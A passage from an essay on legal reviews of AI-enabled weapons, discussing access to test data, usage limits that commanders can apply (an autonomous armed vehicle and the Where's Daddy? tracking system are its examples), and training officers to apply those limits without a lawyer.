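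Lawyers without technical training can also improve the evidence by negotiating a contract that entitles the government to the training and test records. The manufacturer then can't withhold them from the reviewer as trade secrets. JAG Reporter, an Air Force legal publication, offers sample clauses for negotiating the delivery of AI-ready data and the rights to it.

### Writing limits that a commander can use

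Buchan argues that a review should be a "dyadic", or two-sided, process, in which the reviewer decides whether forces may have the weapon and also helps commanders use it lawfully. His reason is that a commander knows who is near the target today, while the reviewer has seen test results that the commander probably hasn't.

Kels's main example is an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it performs well. Under Australia's guide, a reviewer can similarly find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

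Buchan bases his argument on Article 36, which doesn't bind the United States, but American reviewers already recommend limits on use. To follow his argument, they would mostly need to change how they present those limits. An opinion written for acquisition officials may be of little use to a company commander, and a classified one may never reach the unit, so reviewers would have to write a short version that soldiers could read and carry.

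The checklist works well for the vehicle because a soldier can see the weather and read the speed. It works less well for another of Buchan's examples, Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people marked as targets to their homes. Using the system risks killing families and neighbours, and since it can track low-ranking fighters, the military gain from a strike may be small. Buchan wants the review to warn commanders of this, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack, and prompt them to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller munition. But the law already requires commanders to take such precautions, so the warning adds little if they are ignoring the law. A firmer condition, such as barring the system's use against low-ranking fighters at home, would probably protect more people.

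The commander may also have to apply the limits without a lawyer. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to make legal advisers available when necessary, and American judge advocates ordinarily advise commanders. In a large war, though, communications may fail or commanders may have to decide too quickly to consult a lawyer. According to a 2026 article in the Army's Field Artillery Professional Bulletin, leaders' current legal training concentrates on military justice and limited aspects of the law of war, and is insufficient for a large war if no judge advocate is readily available.

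Sari and Evans write that commanders may rely on the work of the people who developed, tested and reviewed a system, but must use its output reasonably and consider other reasonably available information. If the drone marks a vehicle as a tank and a scout reports a school bus at the same spot, the commander can't rely on the review to justify the strike. Before handing over the weapon, a judge advocate could take the unit's officers through cases like this one, including some just outside the tested conditions. Officers need to practise applying a general rule like "take feasible precautions" beforehand, though they can apply a specific limit like "don't use above 20 kilometres an hour on rough ground" without help.
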